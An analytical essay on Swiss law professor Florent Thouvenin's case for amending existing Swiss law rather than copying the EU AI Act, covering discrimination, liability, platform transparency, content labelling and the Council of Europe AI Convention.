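# Florent Thouvenin on how Switzerland should regulate AI compared with the EU

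## Who Thouvenin is and what the 2021 position paper proposed

Florent Thouvenin, who is Swiss, holds the chair for information and communications law at the University of Zurich. Since 2021 he has argued that Switzerland should not copy the European Union's approach to artificial intelligence, which is now law as the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Switzerland is not an EU member and does not have to adopt the Act. Thouvenin thinks it should start from the harms that AI can cause, check how far existing law deals with them, and amend that law where it falls short. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, chose a similar approach in February 2025.

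According to his University of Zurich CV, Thouvenin worked as an attorney at a Zurich business law firm from 2007 to 2015. For part of that time he also taught at the University of St. Gallen, where he directed the Research Center for Information Law. He took over the Zurich chair in 2014 and became full professor in early 2022. His current university profile page, *Florent Thouvenin*, lists copyright and data protection law as his particular fields. He chairs the steering committee of the university's Center for Information Technology, Society, and Law (ITSL) and is president of the Swiss Forum for Communications Law, which holds conferences on data protection. In 2021 he directed the Digital Society Initiative (DSI), the University of Zurich's interdisciplinary centre for research on digitalisation.

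Much of his work on AI belongs to a project he led with Nadja Braun Binder, professor of public law at the University of Basel. According to ITSL's *Comprehensible Algorithms*, the project aimed to draft legal norms that parliament could use, some general and some specific to public administration and the media. The University of Basel has also used the English name "Traceable algorithms" for the project. The Mercator Foundation Switzerland funded it from July 2021 to June 2024. The team published seven white papers, three on transparency and one each on copyright, discrimination, manipulation and data protection.

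### Kinds of rule, and the AI Act

A horizontal rule applies in every sector of the economy. Switzerland's federal Data Protection Act is horizontal because banks, hospitals and online shops all have to follow it when they handle personal data. A sector-specific rule covers one field or product, as the approval rules for medical devices do. A technology-neutral rule applies in the same way whatever technology someone uses, even if they use none. A ban on rejecting job applicants because of their origin is technology-neutral if it covers both personnel managers and software.

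A horizontal rule may therefore be technology-neutral or not. The AI Act applies in almost all sectors, but only where AI is used. Thouvenin objects to making the technology the object of the law. He does not oppose horizontal rules as such, and several of his own proposals are horizontal.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits some practices, including certain forms of social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse for it) and of harmful manipulation. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applications or assesses creditworthiness, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. Separate transparency duties apply to deepfakes and to chatbots, whose users must be able to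 tell that they are dealing with a machine. Makers of general-purpose models, the large models that developers can build into many different products, must document them and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable ones must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission's draft of 21 April 2021, to which the Swiss academics were reacting, had no rules on general-purpose models.

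### Whom Swiss fundamental rights bind

The Swiss Federal Constitution forbids discrimination on grounds such as origin, sex, age or disability, but this ban binds the state and mostly does not apply to companies and individuals. The usual exception is the right to equal pay for women and men, which an employee can invoke directly against a private employer. This limited protection is why so much of the discussion concerns private companies.

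Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, give examples of discrimination by a public authority and by a private company. Austria's public employment service used a statistical model that rated the job prospects of women and people with disabilities lower. The constitution would apply to a Swiss authority that did the same. Airbnb's software led the company to exclude an American sex worker who had booked a private trip with her partner. Swiss law offers only scattered protection against such discrimination by private companies: the acts on gender equality and on disability, a criminal provision on discrimination and incitement to hatred, and some clauses in treaties with the EU. The six professors suggest that courts could close part of the gap by treating discrimination as a violation of personality under Article 28 of the Civil Code, the general clause that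 protects a person's dignity and private sphere against others.

### From the June article to the workshop in Balsthal

Braun Binder, Burri and colleagues published their article in the online law journal *Jusletter* on 28 June 2021, about two months after the Commission's draft. All six authors, including Thouvenin, were law professors, and they complained that Switzerland had stayed largely passive. In December 2019 a federal working group had found essentially no need for new regulation. The professors contrasted this with blockchain technology, where parliament had moved surprisingly fast and, in their view, had helped Switzerland establish itself as a location for the industry. The 2020 statute they referred to had adapted existing federal law to the technology, and they recommended the same method for AI.

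They reasoned that AI raises many different questions in many areas of law, so a single statute would make little sense. They wanted selective changes in each area, with an expert commission to prevent contradictions between them. They also wanted the general rules to be technology-neutral, but conceded that neutral wording only keeps a rule from missing new cases altogether and cannot stop new technology from changing the rule's effects. They thought neutral wording was hardly possible for cars and medical devices, and proposed putting the technical detail into ordinances, which are easier to change than statutes.

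Four of the six, Braun Binder, Thomas Burri, Melinda Lohmann and Thouvenin, later signed the Digital Society Initiative's *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). This position paper came out of a workshop in Balsthal, in north-western Switzerland, from 26 to 28 August 2021. Its 16 authors include computer scientists and social scientists as well as lawyers. Two of them, Anna Mätzener and Matthias Spielkamp, represented AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a non-governmental organisation that studies automated decision-making.

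Three federal officials took part in the workshop but did not sign the paper: Monique Cossali Sauvain of the Federal Office of Justice, Roger Dubach of the foreign ministry and Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications. They represented Switzerland on the Council of Europe committee that was then exploring a legal framework for AI, so people inside the administration knew of the proposals from the start. The group presented the paper to more than 120 people in Zurich on 10 November 2021, and DIZH's *A legal framework for artificial intelligence* (2021) announced a session with members of parliament in Bern for 29 November.

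### No AI law, but many amendments

The authors avoid the term "artificial intelligence" because they think it misleads people and feeds vague fears. They write "algorithmic systems" instead, by which they mean the use of such technologies in a social setting, whatever the technique. This choice reflects their legal argument that if law becomes necessary only when a system affects people, systems with the same effects should fall under the same rules, even if they use different techniques.

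The position paper's central recommendation is therefore to combine general and sector-specific norms, mainly through "selective adaptation of existing laws", rather than pass a general "AI law" or "algorithm law". The authors hold that most of the problems also exist without algorithmic systems, though the systems can give them a new scale. On the panel in November, Thouvenin said that regulation should address the problem and not the technology, as Graf and Obrecht (2021) report in *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz*. Dubach told the same audience that international discussions leaned instead towards horizontal regulation of AI and towards binding private persons to the same duties as the state.

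To improve transparency, the paper proposes that anyone who interacts with an algorithmic system should be able to recognise it as one. It would add a labelling duty to the Data Protection Act, since such interaction generally involves personal data. People whom an automated decision affects in a relevant way should be told which data and criteria were decisive, in terms a layperson can follow, so that they can challenge the result. The paper also suggests a public register of the areas in which the state administration uses such systems. The register would include the origin of the data, the legal basis, the purpose, the responsible body, the logic of the system and who helped to develop it.

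The 2021 position paper proposes a general equal treatment law against private discrimination. This goes further than the June article, which supported a new ban only if Article 28 of the Civil Code proved too weak. The position paper calls for little action on data protection, on the grounds that algorithmic systems raise no fundamentally new questions about personal data.

The preference for amendments was still evident in September 2024. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Schweiz*, from the closing event of the Mercator project that month, Braun Binder, Volz and Thouvenin (2024) sorted the action needed into new statutes, amendments and new applications of existing norms. The equal treatment law was the only new statute on their list.

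### Manipulating citizens and manipulating consumers

The authors regard manipulation as an old phenomenon that has become more efficient. Advertising has always tried to influence people, and the authors consider it mostly harmless when it is unspecific and easy to recognise. Otherwise, they think the right response depends on whether someone is acting as a citizen or as a consumer.

For citizens, the authors want to protect the democratic formation of opinion. A platform can show each person or small group different political content, and some claims then never reach the public debate, where others could refute them. The authors therefore ask for transparency about how content is distributed. Facebook, for example, would have to disclose its criteria for displaying content, suppressing it or marking it as problematic. The authors do not want the law to judge the statements themselves, because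 freedom of expression weighs heavily here.

For consumers, the law has to protect free choice and working competition. The Unfair Competition Act already covers false and misleading information. The authors are less sure about feeds that keep serving new content so that users stay and see more advertising, and they would examine whether the law should intervene, above all for minors. They think it may be enough to let both consumers and voters undo the result. Consumers could get a right of withdrawal, as they already have for doorstep and telephone sales, though this would not help with the hours a teenager has spent on a feed. Voters can already contest a ballot that false information has significantly influenced.

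The paper has 16 signatories, so it is a poor guide to Thouvenin's own view on any single point. His view on manipulation is on record because he gave the talk on it in November. Graf and Obrecht report that he started from a common definition with four elements: intent, covert influence on a decision, an advantage for the manipulator, and the exploitation of a vulnerability. He kept only the covert influence and replaced the manipulator's advantage with the victim's disadvantage, as the EU draft did, because the law normally deals with damage to others. He thought intent was unsuitable because private law depends mainly on effects and because intent is hard to prove. He also rejected vulnerability as a general condition, since ordinary people fall for manipulation too. He admitted that nobody can draw the line between permissible influence and manipulation in the abstract.

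In 2024 the project team defined manipulation much more narrowly. In their slides from that year, Braun Binder and colleagues describe it as deliberately influencing a decision with the intention that the person harms herself. This definition centers on intent, which Thouvenin had wanted to drop, so it would probably not cover a platform that only aims to increase viewing time.

### Liability, approval and bans

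Under general Swiss liability law, an injured person usually has to prove fault, which is difficult when an algorithmic system caused the damage. Strict liability removes that burden because the operator pays whether or not he was careless. Swiss law already imposes it on keepers of motor vehicles. The position paper opposes imposing strict liability on all operators of algorithmic systems, but proposes examining it for further sectors, where lawmakers can match it to the safety rules that operators must meet beforehand.

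They are more definite about manufacturers. The Product Liability Act, which mirrors a 1985 EU directive, assumes that a product is a physical object that does not change after it leaves the factory. Software that its maker updates, or that keeps learning from its users, does not fit that assumption. The authors want the Act to recognise algorithmic systems as products and to make manufacturers responsible for their safe further development, with a defence if someone else has interfered improperly.

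In the June article, Braun Binder and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a manufacturer could avoid liability by arguing that nobody could foresee what a learning system would do. The Act does excuse risks that science could not have recognised when the product came on the market. The professors answer that this excuse should fail, because a system may be known to be dangerous in general even if its individual actions are unforeseeable. They also urge Switzerland not to simply follow the EU on product liability, as it had done before. In 2024, the EU replaced its old directive with one that expressly covers software.

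Vehicles and medical devices already need official approval before sale. If a system changes afterwards, that approval may no longer cover it. The authors therefore propose "life cycle regulation", in which the authorities review the system again at each appropriate step of its development. The authors would also consider new approval procedures for care robots, cleaning robots and toys, and for predictive tools in law enforcement.

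Finally, they name two applications that Switzerland might ban or suspend through a moratorium: facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition in public spaces, which could lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring that governs access to basic resources such as credit or social security. They ask only that someone examine the matter, whereas AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's *Position Paper*, the organisation's own summary, describes bans or moratoria as the only option for such uses. The list overlaps with the prohibitions in the EU draft, and the June article had openly modelled its duty to inform people about AI on that draft. The Swiss authors agreed with the EU on a fair number of the problems, but they did not want its catalogue of duties for high-risk systems.

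On the last page of the position paper, the authors write that Swiss companies that want to offer or use such systems on the European market will have to comply with EU law whatever Switzerland decides. They see no reason to copy the same requirements into Swiss law, since this would needlessly burden companies that do not sell there, or do not yet. For those companies, they propose a general ban on discrimination instead of detailed requirements on risk management and data quality. The benefit depends on how many Swiss developers can live from the home market, at least for a time, which the authors do not estimate. Another drawback, already mentioned in the June article, is that Swiss products and services could lose access to the single market if Swiss rules diverge too far from the EU's.

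## Why he opposes copying the EU AI Act

Thouvenin set out his case against the AI Act in a 2024 article with Stephanie Volz, the managing director of ITSL, in the journal of the Bernese lawyers' association. The Federal Council was still preparing its decision at the time. Thouvenin and Volz (2024) see two realistic options for Switzerland. It can apply its existing laws and amend them selectively, or it can copy the Act into Swiss law without being obliged to, which Swiss lawyers call autonomous adoption.

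### Regulating a technology that keeps changing

Thouvenin and Volz give most weight to the argument that the Act is not technology-neutral in the sense lawyers usually mean. The EU calls it neutral because it treats all kinds of AI alike. They argue that if lawmakers regulate a technology early in its development, they may miss the problems that matter, hold the technology back or cause unforeseen effects. They cite the drafting of the Act, during which lawmakers rewrote the definition of an AI system several times and had to revise and extend an already advanced draft after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

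That history can also count in the EU's favour, because the EU noticed the gap and filled it before adopting the Act. A technology-neutral statute would not have needed that correction, but it might have contained nothing on general-purpose models. Some duties make sense only for AI. Thouvenin and Volz want operators of AI systems to tell people when they are interacting with one, as the AI Act requires, so not all of their proposals are technology-neutral.

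The EU amended the Act again in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. If Switzerland had copied the 2024 text, it would now have to update its copy. However, these bans target a specific harm, as Thouvenin wants legislation to do, and the EU was able to add them to a law about a technology.

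### Costs and fines

Thouvenin and Volz expect the duties for high-risk systems to be expensive and to strengthen the large technology companies, which can afford compliance, lawyers and any fines. They think the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has had this effect for years, but cite no figures. They also mention that Meta held back a new model from the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty. That example fits their argument less well, because Meta is one of the large companies they expect such rules to strengthen.

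A company that breaches the high-risk or transparency duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For prohibited practices, the limits are €35 million or 7%. The higher amount normally applies, but small and medium-sized firms face the lower one. The table shows the limits for a small firm, a very large one and a mid-sized company that is too big to qualify for the lower amount.

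| Annual turnover | Ceiling for high-risk and transparency duties | Ceiling for prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small firm) | €300,000 (3%) | €700,000 (7%) |
| €200 million (no relief) | €15 million (7.5%) | €35 million (17.5%) |
| €100 billion | €3 billion (3%) | €7 billion (7%) |

With the relief, the maximum fine is the same share of turnover for the small firm as for the large one. Without it, the small firm could owe one and a half times its annual turnover for breaching a high-risk duty. The mid-sized company faces the highest maximum relative to its turnover, because the fixed amount exceeds 3% of turnover for any company below €500 million. Thouvenin and Volz know about the relief and still think the fines could keep small providers out of the EU. Their argument is stronger on the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed. Technical documentation costs a provider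 with ten customers about as much as one with ten thousand.

The European Union has since conceded that the burden is "heavier than expected". It has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest. Documentation also becomes simpler for them and for somewhat larger companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These changes support Thouvenin's argument about costs more than his objection in principle, because the EU attributes the extra burden to late technical standards and slow national authorities, and it has kept the main duties.

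### Duplication of product safety law

The AI Act is a kind of product safety law, but it covers very different products once they contain AI. Some of these, such as medical devices and toys, already have their own safety rules, so Thouvenin and Volz expect duplications and contradictions. They would instead review the rules for each product and adapt them to AI where necessary.

The EU maintains that the Act complements these rules without duplicating them, because it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model. Manufacturers can also build the extra checks into their existing risk management. Yet in the same 2026 regulation, the EU accepts that the Act might overlap with its machinery law, and moves machinery to a "sectoral approach". The Commission must write the AI requirements for machines into the machinery regulation, where they are to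 apply by August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that duties under the AI Act can be limited.

For machinery, the EU has thus adopted the method that Thouvenin and Volz recommend. The new machinery rules must still protect people to the same standard as the AI Act. Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and their own sector's rules.

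### What a compliant company can still do

Thouvenin and Volz also object that, apart from its list of prohibited practices, the Act neither forbids particular acts nor gives injured people a claim to compensation. A company could fulfil every requirement and still discriminate against people, manipulate them or cause damage. Angela Müller, who led the policy team at AlgorithmWatch, had similarly pointed out in *Der Artificial Intelligence Act der EU* (2022) that the Commission's draft gave the people affected by AI systems no direct rights. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and request an explanation of some decisions, but still gives them no right to damages.

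This argument is incomplete as a criticism of EU law, because the EU meant the Act to work alongside its data protection law, anti-discrimination directives and product liability rules. The argument is stronger for Switzerland, which has no general ban on discrimination by private parties, so a copied Act would lack one of the laws it relies on. But that shows only that copying the Act would not be enough, and someone could accept the argument and want both the Act and a ban on discrimination.

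Laws about harm can also come too late, because damages cannot undo an injury caused by a faulty system. Thouvenin and Volz would keep preventive rules for dangerous products such as vehicles and medical devices. Lending and recruitment have no comparable approval procedure, so a rejected applicant would have to notice the wrong and then sue. The Data Protection Act partly closes this gap by requiring companies to assess high-risk data processing in advance.

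Their approach is least developed for large-scale risks from general-purpose models. The article has only one sentence on the Act's chapter about these models. It cites the 2024 interim report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but only as evidence that AI is at an early stage. The harms it discusses mostly affect identifiable people, such as someone who loses a job opportunity or whose data a company misuses. If a model helped criminals shut down a power grid, the damage could exceed what its developer could pay, and no sector-specific regulator would have been responsible for testing the model beforehand. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to test for serious risks. Switzerland may benefit from this without copying the Act, because nearly all of these companies are based elsewhere and want to sell in the EU. It would then depend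 on European supervision, and the article does not discuss whether that is acceptable.

### Why the EU passed the Act anyway

Thouvenin and Volz partly attribute the Act, which they consider flawed, to the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate for the internal market and on data protection, but has little say over education or law enforcement. By regulating AI as a technology, it gained influence in those fields too. It also wanted to prevent member states from passing conflicting national laws.

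They consider the wish to set a global standard even more important. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced this aim in November 2019, with the data protection regulation as the model. Lawyers use the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies abroad follow EU rules because they want to sell in the EU, and other states then align their laws with those rules. Thouvenin and his co-authors think that only conditions for market access can achieve this, and that a law about the harmful effects of AI inside the EU could not. They add that the Commission wanted the Act finished before its term ended in 2024, which left no time to question the approach.

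Neither reason applies to Switzerland, which does not need an internal market power to legislate and cannot expect the world to follow its rules. But the EU's motives are weak evidence of whether the Act works. The Act also has aims that Switzerland shares, such as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The claim about harmful effects is doubtful too. Müller compares the reach of the AI Act with that of EU competition law, which also binds companies abroad and concerns effects on the European market.

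Müller expected the Act to cover a considerable share of Swiss AI providers directly, because they sell in the EU or customers there use their systems' output. A separate Swiss approach saves these providers little. Thouvenin and Volz reply that they must comply with the Act anyway, a point also made in the 2021 position paper, and that Switzerland can offer other providers an advantage only if its rules differ from the EU's.

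### Access to the EU market

The best argument for copying the Act is easier access to the EU market. Many products need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the applicable rules, before anyone may sell them. Under a 1999 agreement, the EU accepts Swiss assessments where it regards the Swiss rules as equivalent. Thouvenin and Volz thought the two sides were unlikely to extend this agreement to AI because, for political reasons, they were no longer updating it for every product.

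Much trade depends on the outcome. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) found in its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) that the AI Act affects 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors when the products contain AI. The agreement does not cover the Act's requirements, so manufacturers would need an additional assessment by a body in the EU.

The outlook has since improved. On 2 March 2026, the two sides signed a package that updates the agreement, though it was not yet in force at that point, according to *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) by MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's association. *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), a Federal Council factsheet published that month, says the parties will have to keep the agreement up to date with EU law. Swiss law will then have to achieve the same result as the EU legislation that the parties include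 in the agreement. The factsheet does not mention AI, and signing the package does not in itself bring the AI Act into the agreement.

In May 2025 the Federal Council told parliament that easier market access would require both equivalent Swiss rules and an amended agreement. Its answer, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, confirms Thouvenin and Volz's point that copying the Act alone would not guarantee anything. But they also dismissed market access as a "vague hope", which is less convincing now that the EU is willing to update the agreement again.

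Switzerland can have rules equivalent to the EU's without a general AI law. Once the EU has written its AI requirements for machines into the machinery regulation, Switzerland could probably match them in its own machinery rules. This would be harder for medical devices, which stay under the AI Act. Providers of credit and recruitment software gain little from mutual recognition, because they generally assess their software themselves.

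### A bank's credit model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model has no information about anyone's origin, but it has learned from past loans that people in certain postcodes default more often. Most residents of those postcodes come from immigrant families. Two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, and the model rejects the one who lives in one of them. The postcode is a proxy, meaning neutral data that correlates with a protected characteristic.

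Under the AI Act, this is a high-risk use. The provider, which is the bank itself if it built the model, must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. To measure the bias, it may need data on ethnic origin, which EU law specially protects. The Act lets the bank use such data if other data would not be enough, but the bank must delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to banks that use someone else's model. Before using the model, the bank must also assess its impact on fundamental rights, and the rejected applicant can ask for an explanation. To get compensation, however, she must rely on national discrimination law. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, and a model on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly.

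Thouvenin and Volz propose three options for Switzerland. The most comprehensive is a general equal treatment act, as in the 2021 position paper. It would have to define when unequal treatment is justified and how serious a disadvantage must be to count. Parliament could limit the act to areas such as work and consumption, ease the burden of proof and protect claimants from heavy court costs. If a bank used postcodes to assess loan applicants, an applicant would argue indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion particularly disadvantages a protected group. The bank would reply that postcodes predict defaults. The act, or later the courts, would have to settle how much predictive value justifies such a disadvantage. Swiss case law offers little guidance because indirect discrimination has so far mattered only in sex discrimination, for instance where employers paid less for typically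 female occupations.

Alternatively, parliament could add a principle to the Data Protection Act that processing personal data must not lead to discrimination against the person concerned. An address is personal data, so the principle would cover the loan decision. The change would be small, and a supervisory authority already exists. But the bank could again try to justify its decision, this time by claiming an overriding interest, which the Act says may exist for credit checks. The new principle would therefore need to make clear that this interest does not excuse discrimination. Thouvenin and Volz think the duty to process data in good faith already forbids discrimination, but they would prefer an explicit rule.

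The third route, which the June 2021 article already suggested, needs no new legislation. The applicant could sue under Article 28 of the Civil Code, claiming that the bank violated her personality, since characteristics such as origin help to define who a person is. The authors consider such a claim straightforward when a decision rests on a protected characteristic. The bank's decision rests on a postcode, so she would have to persuade the court that using this proxy amounts to the same thing.

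A rejected loan applicant sees only her own rejection, whichever legal route she takes to challenge it. Thouvenin and Volz note that statistical tests can expose discrimination more easily in software than in a loan officer's decisions, and that a bank can also correct software more easily. The AI Act requires someone to look for bias but leaves the ban on discrimination to other laws. The Swiss laws she could rely on contain such a ban but do not themselves require the bank to test its model. Switzerland could add a testing requirement without adopting the rest of the Act.

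Victims may also be slow to complain. In *Diskriminierung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Thouvenin, Volz and colleagues cite a 2022 psychological study which found that discrimination by algorithms causes less moral outrage than discrimination by humans.

Thouvenin and Volz did not choose between the three routes in their 2024 article. In 2025 they wrote a legal opinion with Nadja Braun Binder and Liliane Obrecht for two federal commissions, the EKF, which deals with women's issues, and the EKR, which deals with racism. The opinion, *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, focuses on racial and gender discrimination. According to the summary published by the EKR, even the protection against discrimination by public authorities is in doubt, because the courts have not settled how far the constitutional ban covers indirect discrimination or combinations of characteristics.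 Swissinfo reports that Braun Binder and Thouvenin now call for a general anti-discrimination law for the public and private sectors. The EKF and EKR based most of their recommendations on the opinion.

### Allies and critics

Thouvenin's approach is only partly sector-specific, because a general anti-discrimination law would apply in every sector. In October 2024, Braun Binder and Thouvenin still favoured the position paper's combination of horizontal and sector-specific rules. In the article with Volz, Thouvenin proposes passing the amendments in a framework act and integrating them into existing statutes as far as possible.

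Like Thouvenin, the business federation economiesuisse opposes copying the AI Act. Its *KI in der Schweiz* (2023) rejects any AI-specific legislation, especially on the EU model, and argues that nobody can define the technology precisely enough for a law. Economiesuisse welcomed the Federal Council's decision not to copy the Act, but asked for rules compatible with those of the EU. Unlike Thouvenin, it thinks that existing law almost always suffices, and cites the personality right and the acts on gender and disability as protection against unequal treatment. It also wants to preserve companies' freedom to choose their contractual partners, which a general equal treatment act would restrict.

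AlgorithmWatch Switzerland (2024) wants more from the state than Thouvenin does. It called for legislation to prevent negative effects and also promote responsible supply chains, sustainable AI development and a fair market. Sustainability and market structure go beyond the individual disadvantages that Thouvenin concentrates on. The organisation's representatives had nevertheless signed the 2021 position paper with him.

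OFCOM reports that most of the 41 federal agencies that answered a government survey in 2024 also considered purely sector-specific rules insufficient, and 80% were open to an overarching approach. They feared that sectors would regulate at different speeds and in contradictory ways. Thouvenin's horizontal proposals answer part of this concern, but an overarching approach could also mean common requirements for AI systems, which he wants to avoid.

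## What he would change to carry out the Council of Europe convention

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the EU. The government wants to make the necessary changes sector by sector and topic by topic where possible. It will accept general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

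The justice ministry has until the end of 2026 to prepare a consultation draft with the ministries for communications and foreign affairs. The main subjects are transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The Federal Office of Justice held a workshop on implementing the convention on 27 October 2025, with separate sessions for each topic (Bundesamt für Justiz, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, 2025).

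The Federal Council does not appear to have published the draft by early December 2026, so its content is still open. In late October, Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that the government was relying on the convention and that a stocktake would show where authorities use AI. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), an advice sheet from Bern University of Applied Sciences, says the consultation is ongoing but treats commenting on it as a later step.

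In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* (*Jusletter*, 30 March 2026), Thouvenin agrees with the Federal Council's refusal to regulate AI as a technology. The article covers transparency and data protection, and only rules for private actors. He thinks the Data Protection Act already meets the convention's general requirement to protect privacy, so most of his proposals concern transparency.

### What the treaty requires of companies

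Thouvenin begins by saying that the convention is not directly applicable. It creates duties for states, and Swiss law has to turn them into duties for anyone else. The Federal Office of Justice reached the same conclusion in its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), although it did not rule out that a court might decide otherwise in an individual case.

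The treaty sets aims and mostly lets states decide how to meet them. States must apply its provisions to their own authorities. For private actors, Article 3 requires states only to address the risks and impacts of AI in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Under Article 1, this purpose is to make activities involving AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Thouvenin then asks which parts of the convention's purpose a Swiss company can affect. He considers the rule of law a task for the state alone. Equal pay for women and men is the only fundamental right he is reasonably sure binds companies. Private actors can affect democracy if they run news media or large communication platforms. He concludes that the treaty requires Swiss rules for private actors only in these situations, though parliament is free to go further.

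The Bundesamt für Justiz reads the treaty more broadly and would apply its provisions to private actors wherever fundamental rights have a direct or indirect effect between them, now or in future. Indirect effect means that courts and lawmakers take fundamental rights into account in private law, for instance when a court interprets the personality right in Article 28 of the Civil Code. Thouvenin accepts that parliament will consider this effect when it writes new rules, but he does not think the effect obliges parliament to write them.

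The treaty's wording favours the broader reading. Article 3 refers to the risks and impacts of private AI, and a hiring program can put equality at risk even if the applicant cannot invoke the constitution against the employer. According to the Bundesamt für Justiz's summary of the explanatory report, states are also expected to examine how private AI affects human rights before they choose their measures. Thouvenin can reply that the treaty creates no new fundamental rights, which the federal lawyers accept. They also see limits, giving the example of a robot mower that cuts only half the lawn, which raises no question of fundamental rights. But although states have a wide choice of measures, they still have to address the risks that private AI poses to these rights.

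The disagreement affects how much companies must explain about their AI systems. Article 8 of the convention requires transparency suited to the context and the risks. According to the explanatory report, this includes explaining, as far as technically possible, how a system works and why it produced a result. Thouvenin opposes a general duty on companies to give such explanations because it would restrict their economic freedom and their property, including trade secrets, and he doubts that it could be proportionate. He would consider such duties for medical devices, autonomous vehicles, drones and critical infrastructure, where they serve a specific public interest.

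### How platforms rank content

A recommender system selects and orders the posts or videos a user sees. Swiss data protection law lets users find out which personal data the platform processes, but not how the system works. They can demand the logic behind an automated decision, but a suggested video does not count as one because it has no legal effect and does not significantly affect them.

The Federal Council's draft act on communication platforms and search engines, published on 29 October 2025, would require large platforms and search engines to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria for their recommendations and the weight given to each. Although the Federal Council proposed this requirement for other reasons, Thouvenin thinks it would also satisfy the AI Convention. He approves of the requirement's technology-neutral wording.

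The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, similarly requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Very large platforms must also offer a version that does not use profiling, whereas Thouvenin's proposal relies on disclosure alone. The direct benefit to users may be small, since he cites research showing that most people do not read privacy policies, and they hardly read terms and conditions more often. Journalists and researchers could still use the information to check whether a platform ranks political content as it claims.

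### Labels for inauthentic content

Article 8 of the treaty also covers identifying AI-generated content, so that people can distinguish it from authentic human work. Swiss law has no general labelling duty, and the Bundesamt für Justiz thought that introducing one might be appropriate. Thouvenin argues that the treaty sets identification as a goal but does not require a label on all AI-generated content. The Bundesamt likewise describes labels and watermarks as possible measures that depend on whether the technology works.

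Thouvenin doubts that a general duty to label AI-generated content will remain useful. He admits that it looks sensible at first, because studies show that people have difficulty recognising such content and adding a label takes little effort. But he thinks the negotiators relied on assumptions from 2022 to 2024, when AI-generated content was still fairly new. He argues that most people no longer assume that a human alone made what they see, and that labels may soon seem outdated. Creators might instead voluntarily label work made entirely by humans and charge more for it, as with handmade goods.

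He gives no evidence that expectations have changed this much. Even a viewer who knows that any video could be fake cannot tell whether a particular one is.

His practical objection to a labelling duty is more convincing. Suppose someone writes an article, has a model rewrite two paragraphs and then edits the result. Lawmakers would have to say how much human work keeps the text from counting as AI-generated. Copyright law has the same difficulty, but there the writer is unsure whether her text is protected, not whether she has a legal duty.

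The EU does not impose a general duty on everyone who publishes AI-generated content either. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of generative systems must make the output recognisable as artificial. Users of these systems must disclose deepfakes and generated texts that inform the public about matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose a text if someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

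In *Transparenz* (July 2024), a white paper from the Mercator project, Thouvenin and Volz saw no need for legislation on labelling AI-generated content. They argued that anyone who wants to deceive people with a deepfake will ignore a labelling duty or remove the label, and that educating the public would help more. They considered a duty for journalism but thought the industry's self-regulation worked well. The Swiss Press Council had issued guidelines in January 2024 that require newsrooms to label content made with AI.

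Thouvenin still considers this sufficient for the media. All the large Swiss news organisations have joined the Press Council and, as far as he can tell, follow the guidelines. The Bundesamt für Justiz doubts that voluntary measures in general can achieve the treaty's aims without some state involvement, such as an obligation to set up self-regulation.

In 2026, however, Thouvenin changed his mind about large platforms and proposed requiring them to label inauthentic content that is politically or socially relevant. They would have to make their users label it and check any post that a user or someone else reports, but they would not have to search for such content. This partly answers his objection from 2024, because the platform can add the label that the deceiver left out.

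The labelling duty would depend on whether users wrongly take the content for authentic, however it was made. A video of a politician altered with ordinary editing software could need a label, while an obviously artificial cartoon would not. Under the Digital Services Act, labelling deceptive images, audio and video is one of several measures that very large platforms may take to reduce systemic risks. Thouvenin would make labelling compulsory, but only for politically or socially relevant content. The government's draft platform act contains no such duty, and he wants parliament to add it.

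He concedes that "politically or socially relevant" is very broad, but accepts this because a label is a mild intervention. Platforms would probably add a label when in doubt, which he considers harmless or even desirable. That seems too optimistic, because before a vote a politician's supporters could report a genuine but embarrassing recording, and a cautious platform might label it as fake.

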